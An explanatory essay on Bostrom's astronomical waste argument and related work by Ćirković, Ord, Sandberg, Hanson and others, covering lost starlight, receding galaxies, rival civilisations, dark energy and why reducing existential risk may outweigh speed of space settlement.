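# Astronomical waste and the urgency of using cosmic resources

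## What astronomical waste means and how Bostrom estimated it

Astronomical waste is the value lost while humanity, or whatever succeeds it, delays expanding into space and leaves usable resources there untouched. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase in a short paper in the journal *Utilitas*. Writers on longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, often cite the paper.

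Bostrom (2003) begins *Astronomical Waste* by observing that "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms", unused energy is falling into black holes, and the universe's negentropy (roughly, energy still ordered enough to do work) is running down. An advanced civilisation, he writes, could have used these resources to create things of value, such as conscious beings with lives worth living.

Economists call the value of a forgone use of a resource its opportunity cost. Coal left in the ground carries little of it, because a later generation can still burn the coal. Starlight does not keep in that way. A star fuses its hydrogen at the same rate whether or not anybody collects the light, and light that nobody collects spreads into intergalactic space, where the expansion of the universe stretches and weakens it. Each year of waiting costs a year's output of every star that people could have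 used, and no later effort brings it back. (The same expansion also carries distant galaxies out of reach, which is a separate loss.)

No existing person is worse off because a distant star's energy goes unused, so the waste is a loss only if a life that never begins can be a loss. Total utilitarians think it can, because they hold that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being across everyone who ever lives. An extra happy life adds to that sum just as a gain to someone already alive does. Bostrom thinks the argument also holds on any other aggregative view, meaning one on which the value of lives adds up without shrinking because many other good lives exist, provided that the view does not discount later lives merely for being later. Such a view can value friendship, noble character or beauty as well as happiness. The argument does not carry over directly to person-affecting views,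 on which creating extra happy people is not in itself a gain.

Bostrom also has to assume that the missing lives would have been good. He calls this a weak assumption because people commonly think that most present lives are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle other stars could presumably provide at least the minimum for a decent life.

### The estimate, step by step

Bostrom wanted a lower bound, so he counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups and clusters that includes the Milky Way. It holds a small part of the resources that settlers might use. He stopped there because the larger the region, the greater the chance that another civilisation will have taken much of it before people from Earth arrive.

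He needs three numbers:

- The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
- The resources of one star could power about 10⁴² computing operations a second. This figure comes from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury on "Matrioshka brains", hypothetical computers built as nested shells around a star and running on its light.
- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second, or fewer.

Multiplying the number of stars by the operations per second per star gives 10⁵⁵ operations per second for the whole supercluster. Dividing that by the operations per second needed to simulate one brain gives 10³⁸ minds running at once. Bostrom adds that simulating the surroundings these minds would experience should not take much more computation. If each mind runs for a hundred years, each century of delay forgoes about 10³⁸ potential lives. A century is about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is about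 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

In Bostrom's estimate, delaying settlement by one second loses a full second of the settled supercluster's output, even though nobody could fill the supercluster within the next million years. This relies on an assumption that the astronomer Milan Ćirković stated explicitly in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (2002), which Bostrom cites. Ćirković assumed that settlement would follow essentially the same course whenever it began, because it would take little time compared with the time over which the supercluster itself changes. Starting a second later would therefore delay the entire history by a second. Every star would burn unused for one more second before anyone reached it, and those lost seconds, added up over all the stars, equal one second of the fully settled supercluster's output.

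Bostrom then repeats the calculation for readers who doubt that a computer could host a person. He assumes that an average star could support about 10¹⁰ biological humans, somewhat more than the six billion or so alive when he wrote in 2003. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) potential lives, over a thousand times the world's population at the time.

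### How much hangs on the inputs

The star count is the most solid of these numbers. Bradbury's 10⁴² is far less so, since it depends on molecular nanotechnology that engineers have only outlined on paper, and other estimates of the same quantity differ widely from it. *Matrioshka Brain* (Eddison, Marsden and colleagues, 2017), published in a student physics journal, puts the output of such a structure at 9 × 10¹⁸ times that of the fastest supercomputer of the day, or roughly 10³⁶ operations a second, a million times below Bradbury's figure. A forum post, *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System*, gives a much higher estimate. It considers a computer that captures all the Sun's light, runs at the temperature of the cosmic background radiation and uses only the minimum energy per bit allowed by the Landauer limit of thermodynamics. Such a computer would process about 1.5 ×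 10⁴⁹ bits a second, some thirteen orders of magnitude above the *Matrioshka Brain* figure, though the comparison is loose because bits and operations are different units.

With the students' lower figure, Bostrom's calculation gives a loss of 10³² simulated lives a century instead of 10³⁸, which is still a billion times his biological estimate. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on uncertain engineering assumptions, but it is very large under either figure.

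The estimate of 10³⁸ simulated lives also rests on a philosophical assumption, and would be further off if that assumption were false. According to the EA Forum entry *Astronomical waste*, which repeats the calculation, the estimate requires that whatever matters morally about a brain, above all consciousness, depends on how its parts work together and not on what they are made of. If that is false, the simulated lives are worth nothing, because nobody is living them. Bostrom needs the biological estimate because it does not depend on this assumption. However, he gives no source for its figure of ten billion people per star and asks the reader to suppose it.

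Both versions also assume that people can settle other stars and that nobody else already has. If these assumptions are only partly true, the harm to the argument is limited. If settlers could use only the Milky Way, with its hundred billion or so stars, the biological loss would fall a hundredfold, to some 300 billion lives a second. If they could never leave the solar system, the estimated loss for the rest of the supercluster would be zero.

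Bostrom handles such doubts by using expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of saving a thousand lives has an expected value of ten lives. If there is only one chance in a million that settling the supercluster is possible, the expected loss on the biological estimate is still about thirty million lives a second. Many people will object to using expected value when it gives such a remote chance so much weight, and correcting the star count would not satisfy them.

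Bostrom says that the exact numbers do not matter for his purposes, only that they are huge. His two estimates differ by about fifteen orders of magnitude, so he is not claiming to know even the order of magnitude. He needs a total so large that hastening settlement by one second would seem to do more good than almost any other good deed, and ten trillion lives is enough for that, as is 10²⁹. The size of the total also doesn't matter when comparing a delay with a risk of never settling at all, because each reduces the same total by some fraction, and only the fractions need to be compared.

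### Ćirković's larger figure

Ćirković's estimate came first and is much bigger than Bostrom's. Walker (2002), in *Practical Cosmology Symposium*, announced Ćirković's paper and an early version of Bostrom's as the first two papers in an online symposium that the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* held that June.

Ćirković starts from thermodynamics, whereas Bostrom starts from a proposed machine. Stars are currently the main producers of entropy in the supercluster, and Ćirković treats that entropy as a measure of the information processing that an advanced civilisation could have done instead. In the expanded version of his paper, *Forecast for the Next Eon*, he divides the energy that 10¹² Suns radiate in a century by the minimum energy needed to process one bit at 2.73 kelvin, the temperature of the cosmic background radiation. The result is 5 × 10⁷⁰ bits, or 5 × 10⁶⁹ if the civilisation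 converts a tenth of the free energy into useful work. Dividing the lower figure by 10²³ bits, an estimate of the complexity of one human being that Ćirković takes from the physicist Freeman Dyson, gives a loss of about 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives for each century of delay.

Ćirković calls estimates of this kind notoriously difficult and speculative, but he regards his own as conservative. The supercluster is several times brighter than he assumed, and he left out other sources of entropy, such as the formation of black holes.

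Bostrom did not consider Ćirković's estimate conservative. He quotes the figure as at least 10⁴⁶ lives a century but sets it aside because it treats all the lost entropy as usable, which no known technology comes close to achieving. He thinks such an assumption does not belong in a lower bound. His description is slightly unfair, since Ćirković counted only a tenth of the energy as useful, but that factor of ten matters little. The estimate still makes the bold assumption that a civilisation could compute close to the physical limit, and Bostrom's objection to that stands.

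A second weakness, which Bostrom does not mention, is that Ćirković probably assumes too little computation per life. At Bostrom's rate of 10¹⁷ operations a second, a hundred years of thought takes about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, while Ćirković allows 10²³ bits for the same life. His figure measures how complex a person is, and simulating a person for a century should take more than that. Using Bostrom's figure, and again treating bits and operations as interchangeable, Ćirković's total falls to around 10⁴³ lives a century. This is still a hundred thousand times larger than Bostrom's total because Ćirković assumes more efficient computers.

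### Late expansion and failed expansion

Bostrom used "astronomical waste" in 2003 for the value lost by expanding late, but many later writers use it for the value lost by never expanding or by expanding badly. The EA Forum entry gives examples of the later use. Carl Shulman wrote of the expected astronomical waste if an asteroid wiped out humanity, and Siebe Rozendal wrote that extinction would itself be an astronomical waste. The entry's editors suggest calling this idea "astronomical stakes" and keeping "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay.

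Bostrom's paper makes it easy to confuse delay with disaster, because he moves from one to the other within a few pages. He defines an existential risk as one in which an adverse outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, and he concludes that reducing such risks matters more than speed. Readers remembered this conclusion, and Peter (2007), in *Astronomical Waste*, a short post on the *Bayesian Investor Blog*, presented the paper as an argument that philanthropy should go chiefly to preventing the extinction of intelligent life.

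The two meanings need separate names because they describe different kinds of loss. The loss from delay grows with the length of the delay, and a civilisation that starts a century late still has nearly all of its potential ahead of it. Extinction eliminates all the remaining potential, whenever it happens. The 10²⁹ figure is the loss from one second's delay, so it is a mistake to use it for human extinction, where the loss would be vastly greater.

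Bostrom's estimate can miss the loss from flawed expansion, because he counts how many lives cosmic resources could support and assumes that those lives are good. Settlers might reach every star in the supercluster on time but fill it with lives of little worth, or create far less value than they could have. How settlement begins could matter more than when it begins if the first wave is path-dependent and also locks in the values of whoever leads it. Path-dependence means that a later outcome depends on an early event that could easily have gone otherwise. Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely.

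Bostrom and Ćirković drew opposite conclusions from similar estimates of the loss. Ćirković concluded that colonisation should start early, and warned that an overly cautious approach might forfeit a substantial fraction of all the conscious experience humanity could have had. He also thought waiting was dangerous, because a civilisation confined to a small region is more exposed to existential risk. Bostrom concluded that safety should come before speed. Later writers are split in the same way, according to an EA Forum entry on speeding up development. Some hold that every delay is a waste, and others reply that where humanity ends up matters more than how fast it gets there. One could also accept that reply and delay settlement until people have thought harder about what to use the stars for. Whether the size of the loss is a reason for haste, safety or deliberation depends first on how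 quickly the resources are being lost.

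## How much of the universe each year of delay puts out of reach

Delay wastes starlight, which Bostrom and Ćirković counted, but it also puts galaxies out of reach. Distant galaxies are moving away, and every year a few of them pass the point beyond which nothing sent from Earth could catch them. Bostrom's figure doesn't include this loss because it covers only the Virgo Supercluster, whose galaxies will stay within reach for roughly another hundred billion years. Across everything that settlers might reach, the loss of galaxies could well be larger than the loss of starlight.

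### Why the reachable region shrinks

Space is expanding, which carries apart galaxies that gravity does not hold together. The expansion has been speeding up for about six billion years. Cosmologists attribute this to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills all of space. In their standard model, ΛCDM, the density of dark energy stays constant while matter thins out, so dark energy comes to dominate. The distances between unbound galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years.

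The distance to a remote galaxy grows while a ship is on its way there, so cosmologists use comoving distance instead. This is the ordinary distance divided by the scale factor, a(t), which is the size of space at time t relative to its size today. A galaxy 10 billion light years away today will always have a comoving distance of 10 billion light years, apart from small changes caused by its own motion.

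Light crosses one light year of space every year, but as space expands, each light year covers less comoving distance. At time t, light covers 1/a(t) comoving light years per year, where a(t) is the size of space relative to today. Once space has doubled in size, light covers half a comoving light year per year, and after another doubling, a quarter. Because the yearly distance keeps halving at regular intervals, the total is finite, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 1. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculated that light leaving Earth now can never get farther than 16.5 billion comoving light years. He named the sphere of that radius the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those in the region astronomers can observe today.

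A signal that leaves a year later misses the first year's progress. The scale factor today is 1, so the signal falls short by one comoving light year, and the radius of the affectable universe shrinks by that amount. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so a small proportional fall in the radius causes a proportional fall three times as large in the volume:

3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion

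Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion a year. Dividing his unrounded count of 17.5 billion galaxies by 5.5 billion gives about three galaxies a year. This is an average, because gravity binds galaxies into groups and clusters, and a whole cluster passes out of reach at about the same time.

The affectable universe will lose almost the same proportion of its comoving volume each year, because its radius in ordinary distance will grow only slightly, from 16.5 billion light years to a limit of about 17.3 billion. In the distant future, a year's delay will shrink the comoving radius by much less than one light year, but the remaining comoving radius will be smaller too. The comoving volume will halve roughly every four billion years.

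### How large the loss is

Ord gives these rounded figures for the share of the reachable galaxies that a delay would lose:

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% |

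In the last row, only the Local Group remains. Its 55 galaxies, including the Milky Way, are bound by gravity, so the expansion of the universe will never separate them.

Ord concludes that these figures are "not really" a cause to rush. The loss is enormous in absolute terms, at thousands of stars every second, but it takes about 50 million years to lose even 1% of the total. He points out that a year's delay would make up for itself if it made spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion, or brought an equally small gain in safety or in the quality of what settlers build. For speed, even one part in 16.5 billion would be enough, because the reachable volume grows with the cube of speed.

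The first galaxies that delay puts out of reach are the ones settlers would have reached last. Ships leaving now at the speed of light could get to half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and to 99% of them within 100 billion. The remaining 1% lies in a thin shell at the edge, which a delay of 50 million years would put out of reach. Ships would take more than 100 billion years to get there, and by then many of today's stars will have burnt out. People who care about the number of galaxies will count these in full, but those who value what settlers could do with a galaxy on arrival may count them for less.

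Slower ships lose the same proportion of their reachable galaxies to a given delay as ships at light speed would. A craft that always travels at a fraction f of light speed covers f times the comoving distance that light covers, so f multiplies the reachable radius both today and after any delay, and cancels out of the ratio of the two radii. The number of reachable galaxies is proportional to the cube of f. At a tenth of light speed, settlers could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, about 20 million, and would lose about one for every three centuries of delay. Ord assumes that travellers keep up their speed by stopping and accelerating again on the way, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting ship.

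The percentages hold for speeds from about 2% to 100% of light speed. A ship at 2% could travel about 330 million light years, and matter begins to look evenly spread only beyond about 300 million, so a slower ship's reach depends on which galaxies are nearby. A ship slower than about 0.2% of light speed might never escape the Milky Way. The last row of the table also changes slightly with speed, since ships travelling at 2% could no longer leave the Local Group after about 80 billion years.

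### What burning stars waste

Bostrom treated starlight as the resource that settlers would live on, but a star radiates only a small part of the energy contained in its mass. Fusion converts less than 1% of the hydrogen it uses into energy, and a star like the Sun fuses only a fraction of its hydrogen. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković calculate in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) that such a star radiates about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime. Ord puts the share for stars in general at under 0.1%. The rest ends up in the burnt-out remnant or in gas that can form new stars.

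A civilisation might extract much more of the energy in matter by using a black hole. Matter falling towards a black hole collects in a disc around it and heats up until it glows. According to a figure Ord cites, 5.7% of the matter's mass becomes light before it falls in, about eighty times the share that a Sun-like star gives off in its lifetime. Settlers could use dead stars as fuel. Nobody knows how to build such a power plant, and Ord acknowledges that it has its own engineering obstacles.

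How much lost starlight matters compared with receding galaxies depends on whether settlers could get energy by feeding stars to black holes. A Sun-like star shines for about ten billion years, so if settlers could use only starlight, a year's delay would waste about a ten-billionth of the star's lifetime output. That is around half the proportional loss from receding galaxies. If they could feed the star to a black hole, the same year of light would be about one part in 800 billion of the usable energy, and the loss from receding galaxies would be about 150 times larger. A year's starlight could have supported the same number of lives in either case, but in the second case those lives are a far smaller share of the total.

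Ćirković's assumption that a late start delays everything equally is reasonable within one supercluster, but for more remote galaxies the delay grows during the journey. A ship that leaves a year late still has one comoving light year left to travel when it would otherwise have arrived. If the journey takes 30 billion years, distances will have grown about sixfold by then, so the ship arrives about six years late. The stars at its destination burn unused for those six extra years, although the loss is still small with a black-hole plant.

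Unmanaged galaxies also lose material in other ways. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that about 2.5% of the mass that goes into stars ends up in black holes, where it can't be used for building, though its energy may still be extractable. Gas also escapes from galaxies in winds, but in large galaxies the gravity of dark matter probably keeps this loss below 4%. Collisions between galaxies throw out gas and stars, and preventing them could use up practically all the ordinary matter it was meant to save. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that none of these losses gives a civilisation short of building material much reason to intervene early. The losses take place over billions of years, so a delay of a few thousand years would add very little to them.

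### Whether a colder universe rewards waiting

Sandberg and colleagues went further and argued that a civilisation would do better to leave most of its energy unused for a very long time. They start from the Landauer limit on the energy needed to erase one bit:

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the computer's heat, and k is Boltzmann's constant. A computer can avoid most of this energy use with logically reversible steps, which erase nothing, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors and clear memory. If T falls by half, the same energy can erase twice as many bits.

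The coldest environment available everywhere is the cosmic background radiation, now at 2.7 kelvin. Its temperature falls as space expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of roughly 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, set by faint radiation from the cosmic horizon. A joule used then would power about 10³⁰ times as much computation as a joule used today. On these figures, the mass-energy of the Earth alone, used then, would power more computation than the mass-energy of the whole observable universe used now.

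Sandberg and colleagues call this waiting aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot summer. They proposed it as a possible answer to the Fermi question of why nobody has seen any aliens. Older civilisations may exist but be mostly inactive, saving their resources for a colder era.

The full gain of 10³⁰ probably cannot be achieved. The colder a computer runs, the longer it takes to shed heat, and at 10⁻³⁰ kelvin even a computer as large as a supercluster would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. Sandberg and colleagues think 10⁻⁸ kelvin is more realistic, since below that temperature errors come mainly from quantum effects that further cooling does not reduce. The cosmic background will cool to that temperature in about 270 billion years, and a joule will then power a few hundred million times as much computation as it does now. Ord repeats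 the argument but treats the larger gain only as an upper bound, because it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably at such low temperatures.

Even if the argument is right, it doesn't justify delaying settlement. The civilisation that Sandberg and colleagues describe expands first, gains control of its raw materials and then sleeps. Galaxies keep receding, so a civilisation that waited before expanding would lose access to them, as Ord's table shows. The argument does weaken the case for *using* resources early. It also weakens the idea that each century they go unused means lives lost for good.

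Two years later, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argued that the gain from waiting mostly does not exist. They summarized the original argument, and Sandberg confirmed that the summary was fair. They say it is a mistake to assume that a computer must shed its entropy (roughly, disorder) into the background radiation. Erasing bits uses up negentropy, or order, and one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature.

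Their main example is two bodies at different temperatures. Heat flowing from the hotter to the colder can drive an engine that powers the erasures, and the entropy goes into the colder body. In the ideal case the process is reversible, and it never involves the background radiation, so the radiation's temperature doesn't matter. The present universe is full of matter that is out of balance in this way, and a civilisation could use that imbalance now without giving up anything later.

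Bennett and colleagues argue that a civilisation would benefit from waiting only once it controlled all the matter it could reach and had brought that matter to a uniform temperature. Its only remaining source of power would then be the difference in temperature between the warm matter and the cooling background. Drawing on this difference continuously would yield very little, while waiting for the coldest possible background would yield more the lower the final temperature. Until that point, they add, the cooling of the universe is one more incentive to take control of as much of it as possible.

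Sandberg and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, and Ord, who describes the strategy after the objection appeared, notes only that others have questioned it. The objection seems strong because it rests on a basic result in thermodynamics and identifies an assumption that the original argument needed but did not defend. If it is right, waiting for a colder universe does not make up for the order that uncontrolled matter loses in the meantime. A star shining into empty space irreversibly increases entropy, although its light is only a small part of the energy it could supply if black-hole power is possible.

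### Rival civilisations

Ord's table does not account for other expanding civilisations. A galaxy can also become unavailable because another civilisation reaches it first, so if others are expanding, the loss from delay depends on how near they are.

S. Jay Olson's *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2017) models two civilisations that start at different times and expand in all directions at the same constant speed. The first to reach a galaxy owns all of it. Olson justifies this rule by assuming self-reproducing spacecraft, which could fill a galaxy in less time than they need to reach the next one. The civilisations neither share nor fight, so each stops where it meets the other. Every point on the boundary is farther from the older civilisation than from the younger by the distance the older one covered during its head start. The boundary is therefore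 a hyperboloid that curves around the younger civilisation.

Olson considers a young civilisation that is about to expand when it sees a rival in the first stage of expansion. If the rival is 3 billion light years away and both travel at 30% of light speed, his formula gives the latecomer about 55% of the volume it would have had alone. At 50% of light speed it gets about 35%, and at 90% only about 6%. The latecomer does worse at high speed because a fast rival follows close behind its own light, so by the time the latecomer can see the rival set out, the rival has already covered most of the distance between them.

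Faster ships therefore help the latecomer only up to about 75% of light speed, and beyond that the rival's head start outweighs the gain. With two such rivals 90 degrees apart in the sky, a latecomer travelling faster than about 76% of light speed would meet a boundary in every direction. Moving the rival from just outside our supercluster to 8 billion light years away changes the latecomer's final volume by a factor of only about two.

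A visible rival would also increase the loss from each further year of waiting. In the example with one rival, Olson's formula implies that the latecomer loses about one part in 2 billion of its remaining share per year of delay at 50% of light speed, and about one part in 300 million at 90%. Without a rival, the loss was one part in 5.5 billion at any speed.

Astronomers have not seen any expanding civilisation, but rivals could exist beyond what they can see. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate how many there are. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at the same speed as other grabby civilisations, visibly changes the regions it controls, prevents civilisations like ours from arising there, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. They estimate each of their model's three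 parameters from something we can observe.

1. **The number of hard steps.** A hard step is an evolutionary advance so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If advanced life needs n of them, the chance that it has appeared by time T grows as T to the power n. Hanson and colleagues take n = 6 as a middle value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range, partly from how soon life began on Earth and how long the planet will remain habitable.
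2. **The birth rate of grabby civilisations.** They treat humanity's date of arrival as a typical date for a civilisation that might become grabby. This is possible even if our descendants never expand, because the date is evidence about when such civilisations can arise.
3. **The speed of expansion.** Slow grabby civilisations would appear as large patches in our sky. Since astronomers see none, Hanson and colleagues infer that grabby civilisations move at a large fraction of light speed, so that few observers would see them before they arrive.

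The model is meant to explain why humans are so early. If advanced life requires several hard steps, most of it should arise around small stars that last far longer than the Sun. Hanson and colleagues find that over 99% of it should appear after today unless the number of hard steps is small and long-lived planets are unsuitable. In the model, grabby civilisations soon fill the universe and prevent later ones from arising, so any civilisation that finds itself in empty space has to be early.

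"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the volume of the universe. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Even 30 million galaxies is only about 0.15% of Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies. If the model is right, we could never have claimed most of the galaxies in Ord's table, however quickly we set out.

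The remaining volume would be more sensitive to delay. For a rough calculation, suppose that rivals are closing in equally from all sides and would meet our descendants after T years of expansion. Each year we wait, the rivals advance by a year's travel, and the meeting point moves towards us by half that distance. We then lose about 3/(2T) of our volume per year. With the range that Hanson and colleagues give for T, the loss is between one part in 1.3 billion and one in 130 million per year, or 4 to 40 times Ord's rate. Even at the highest rate, a delay of a thousand years would put less than one part in 100,000 out of reach.

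All these estimates depend on contested assumptions. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, the astronomer David Kipping (2026) notes that other researchers have forcefully challenged the hard-steps idea, and he builds a model without it. The model's only inputs are the rate at which galaxies spontaneously launch self-spreading waves, the speed of those waves and the earliest date they can start. If waves travel at a tenth of light speed and can start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be full by now if more than about one galaxy in a million had launched one. Near light speed, one in a billion would be enough. Our existence is evidence that launches are rarer than that, or at least not much more common. Rates just under these limits would still leave thousands of slow rivals in the affectable universe, or a handful of fast ones.

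An empty sky is also weaker evidence against rival civilisations if their expansion is hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that automated industry could spread without the large energy signatures that astronomers look for. Ord describes a similar strategy, in which a civilisation delays all visible activity in each galaxy until the light from it could no longer warn anyone ahead. Hanson and colleagues allow that astronomers may have overlooked subtle signs of grabby civilisations, in which case they would expect a lower expansion speed.

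Another difficulty is how to reason from our own existence. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) uses the Self-Indication Assumption, under which people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all possible observers. This favours hypotheses on which many observers are in our situation. There are more such observers if expanding civilisations are slow and rare, because more space stays empty for newcomers.

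In Olson and Ord's model, applying the Self-Indication Assumption divides the prior probability of each expansion speed v by v³. It also divides the prior probability of each value of q, the chance that a civilisation like ours goes on to expand, by q. This raises the probability of a speed of 10% of light speed, relative to 90%, by a factor of 729. Olson and Ord take v to be the highest practical speed for everyone, so the same reasoning lowers the estimate of how much of the universe humans could reach. A thorough search of the sky that found nobody would move the estimate of v part of the way back up. People who reject the Self-Indication Assumption have no reason to make either adjustment.

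### If dark energy is not constant

Ord's figures and the models of rival civilizations also both depend on ΛCDM being correct. In his earlier *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), Olson expected his conclusions to survive small corrections to the cosmological measurements, as long as ΛCDM remained the standard model.

Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number, w, which is its pressure divided by its energy density. ΛCDM sets w at exactly −1. Ord works through the alternatives:

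- If w lies between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and there is still a limit to what ships can reach. The limit is farther away, so a year's delay costs a smaller share.
- If w is above −1/3, the acceleration ends. Light leaving Earth could eventually pass any number of galaxies, and delay would only postpone arrival.
- If w is below −1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms in a "Big Rip". Settlers would have a finite time, and waiting would cost them more. Sandberg and colleagues think that for plausible values of w the end is probably so distant that aestivation would still make sense.

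When Ord wrote, measurements put w within about 10% of −1. Data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a galaxy survey in Arizona, have since given cosmologists some reason to doubt that w is constant. Sound waves in the early universe left a characteristic spacing between galaxies, and DESI uses this spacing as a ruler to measure how space has expanded over the past 11 billion years. The DESI distances alone fit a constant w = −1 well, but in March 2025 the collaboration reported that combining them with measurements of the background radiation favoured dark energy that changes over time, at 3.1 sigma. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a discrepancy that large about once in 500 trials.

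Adding distances to exploding stars gave a significance of 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue. The team behind the catalogue with the highest value later recalibrated it, which lowered that value to about 3.2 sigma. Physicists usually require 5 sigma to claim a discovery, so this is a serious hint that could still disappear.

The DESI survey data favour dark energy that has been weakening in recent cosmic history. If it kept weakening for long enough, the expansion of the universe would stop accelerating, and the affectable universe would have no edge. But DESI measures the past, and the size of the affectable universe depends on what dark energy does over the next hundred billion years. The formula that cosmologists fit to the data is a convenient summary, and no tested theory justifies extending it that far.

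Ord doubts that a civilisation would have unlimited resources even if the reachable universe had no edge. Most matter may decay before ships reach the most distant galaxies. And if civilisations have some chance of arising in any given place, an expanding one would eventually meet others on every side. The amount lost by delaying would then depend mainly on how soon those others set out.

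## Why Bostrom ranks safety above speed

A year's delay loses a vast number of potential lives but only a minute fraction of the whole, and the fraction is what matters for Bostrom's ranking. In the third part of his paper, Bostrom admits that the size of the loss looks like a utilitarian argument for developing technology as fast as possible. He then argues that utilitarians should draw a different lesson. His reasoning has five premises, and he puts the last two as conditions:

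1. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a civilisation that starts late loses only a tiny share of their output.
2. The delays that people could realistically cause or prevent last years or decades.
3. An existential catastrophe destroys all or nearly all of the same future, and nobody can reverse it.
4. What people do now can change the probability of such a catastrophe.
5. People should maximise the expected number of worthwhile lives.

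Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For a standard utilitarian, reducing this risk is "priority number one, two, three and four", and even the slightest effect on the chance of settlement outweighs an effect on when it happens. He reduces this to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!", which is close to Maxipok, the rule of thumb he had proposed a year earlier for maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

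Bostrom hardly needs the premise that the delays people can affect last only years or decades, because even a delay of ten thousand years is tiny compared with a billion years. He depends much more on the premises that the future is long, that catastrophe is permanent and that people can affect its probability.

### How much delay a percentage point buys

Let p be the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe and goes on to settle the galaxies it can reach. Suppose that waiting T years would raise this probability by dp. Waiting also shrinks the reachable region by about one part in 5.5 billion a year, so the expected value changes from p to (p + dp) × (1 − T/5.5 billion). For small changes, the delay pays if

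dp/p > T / 5.5 billion

If p is 0.8 and the delay raises it by 0.01, then dp/p is 0.0125. Multiplying this by 5.5 billion years gives a break-even delay of about 69 million years.

This is almost seven times Bostrom's figure, but consistent with it, since he wrote "over 10 million years". He does not show his working, but an extra percentage point in the chance of success would justify a delay of 10 million years if the resources lasted exactly a billion years and success were otherwise nearly certain. Using 5.5 billion years multiplies his figure by 5.5. Dividing by p multiplies it by a further 1.25, because an extra percentage point is a larger proportional gain when the chance of success is lower. At p = 0.1, an extra percentage point would justify a delay of more than 500 million years.

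The conclusion does not depend on the exact rate of loss. The most pessimistic estimate for a universe with rival civilisations was one part in 130 million a year, and at that rate cutting existential risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of 1.6 million years.

### The danger of waiting

So far the calculation treats waiting as safe. In fact humanity also faces background risk, the yearly chance of existential catastrophe that continues while settlement is postponed. If this is 0.1% a year, each year of waiting removes a thousandth of the expected value, which is about 5.5 million times what receding galaxies remove. With r for the background risk, the condition for a short delay becomes

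dp/p > T × (r + 1/5.5 billion)

Here p is the chance of success, leaving out the background risk during the added wait. The galaxies lost by waiting now make almost no difference. In the worked example, the one-percentage-point gain in safety justifies a delay of about 12 years instead of 69 million.

| Delay at 0.1% background risk | Chance of catastrophe during the delay | Chance of success needed afterwards, if it would have been 80% without delay |
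|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.0% | 80.8% |
| 50 years | 4.9% | 84.1% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 88.4% |
| 200 years | 18.1% | 97.7% |

After about 223 years, the delay could not pay even if it made everything that followed perfectly safe.

The 0.1% is only an illustration, but it falls within the range of published estimates. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2022), the philosopher Christian Tarsney attributes the most pessimistic academic estimate to the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity even odds of surviving the century, which implies a risk of about 0.7% a year. Most of the other estimates Tarsney reviews imply at least 0.01%. Even a risk of one in a million a year, roughly what a mammal-like species lifespan of a million years would suggest, means an expected loss 5,500 times as large as the loss from receding galaxies.

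Delay is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers total risk, including the risk during the delay itself. This is compatible with Bostrom's ranking, because he recommends safety, and the safest course may be a fast one, as Ćirković believed.

Whether to hurry or wait depends on how the risk arises. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which accumulate with time, from step risks, which come from making a transition. Asteroid impact is a state risk for as long as humanity lives on one planet without defences, so ending that condition sooner reduces the total risk. A step risk ends when the transition is complete, and its size does not necessarily depend on how long the transition takes. Bostrom's example is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

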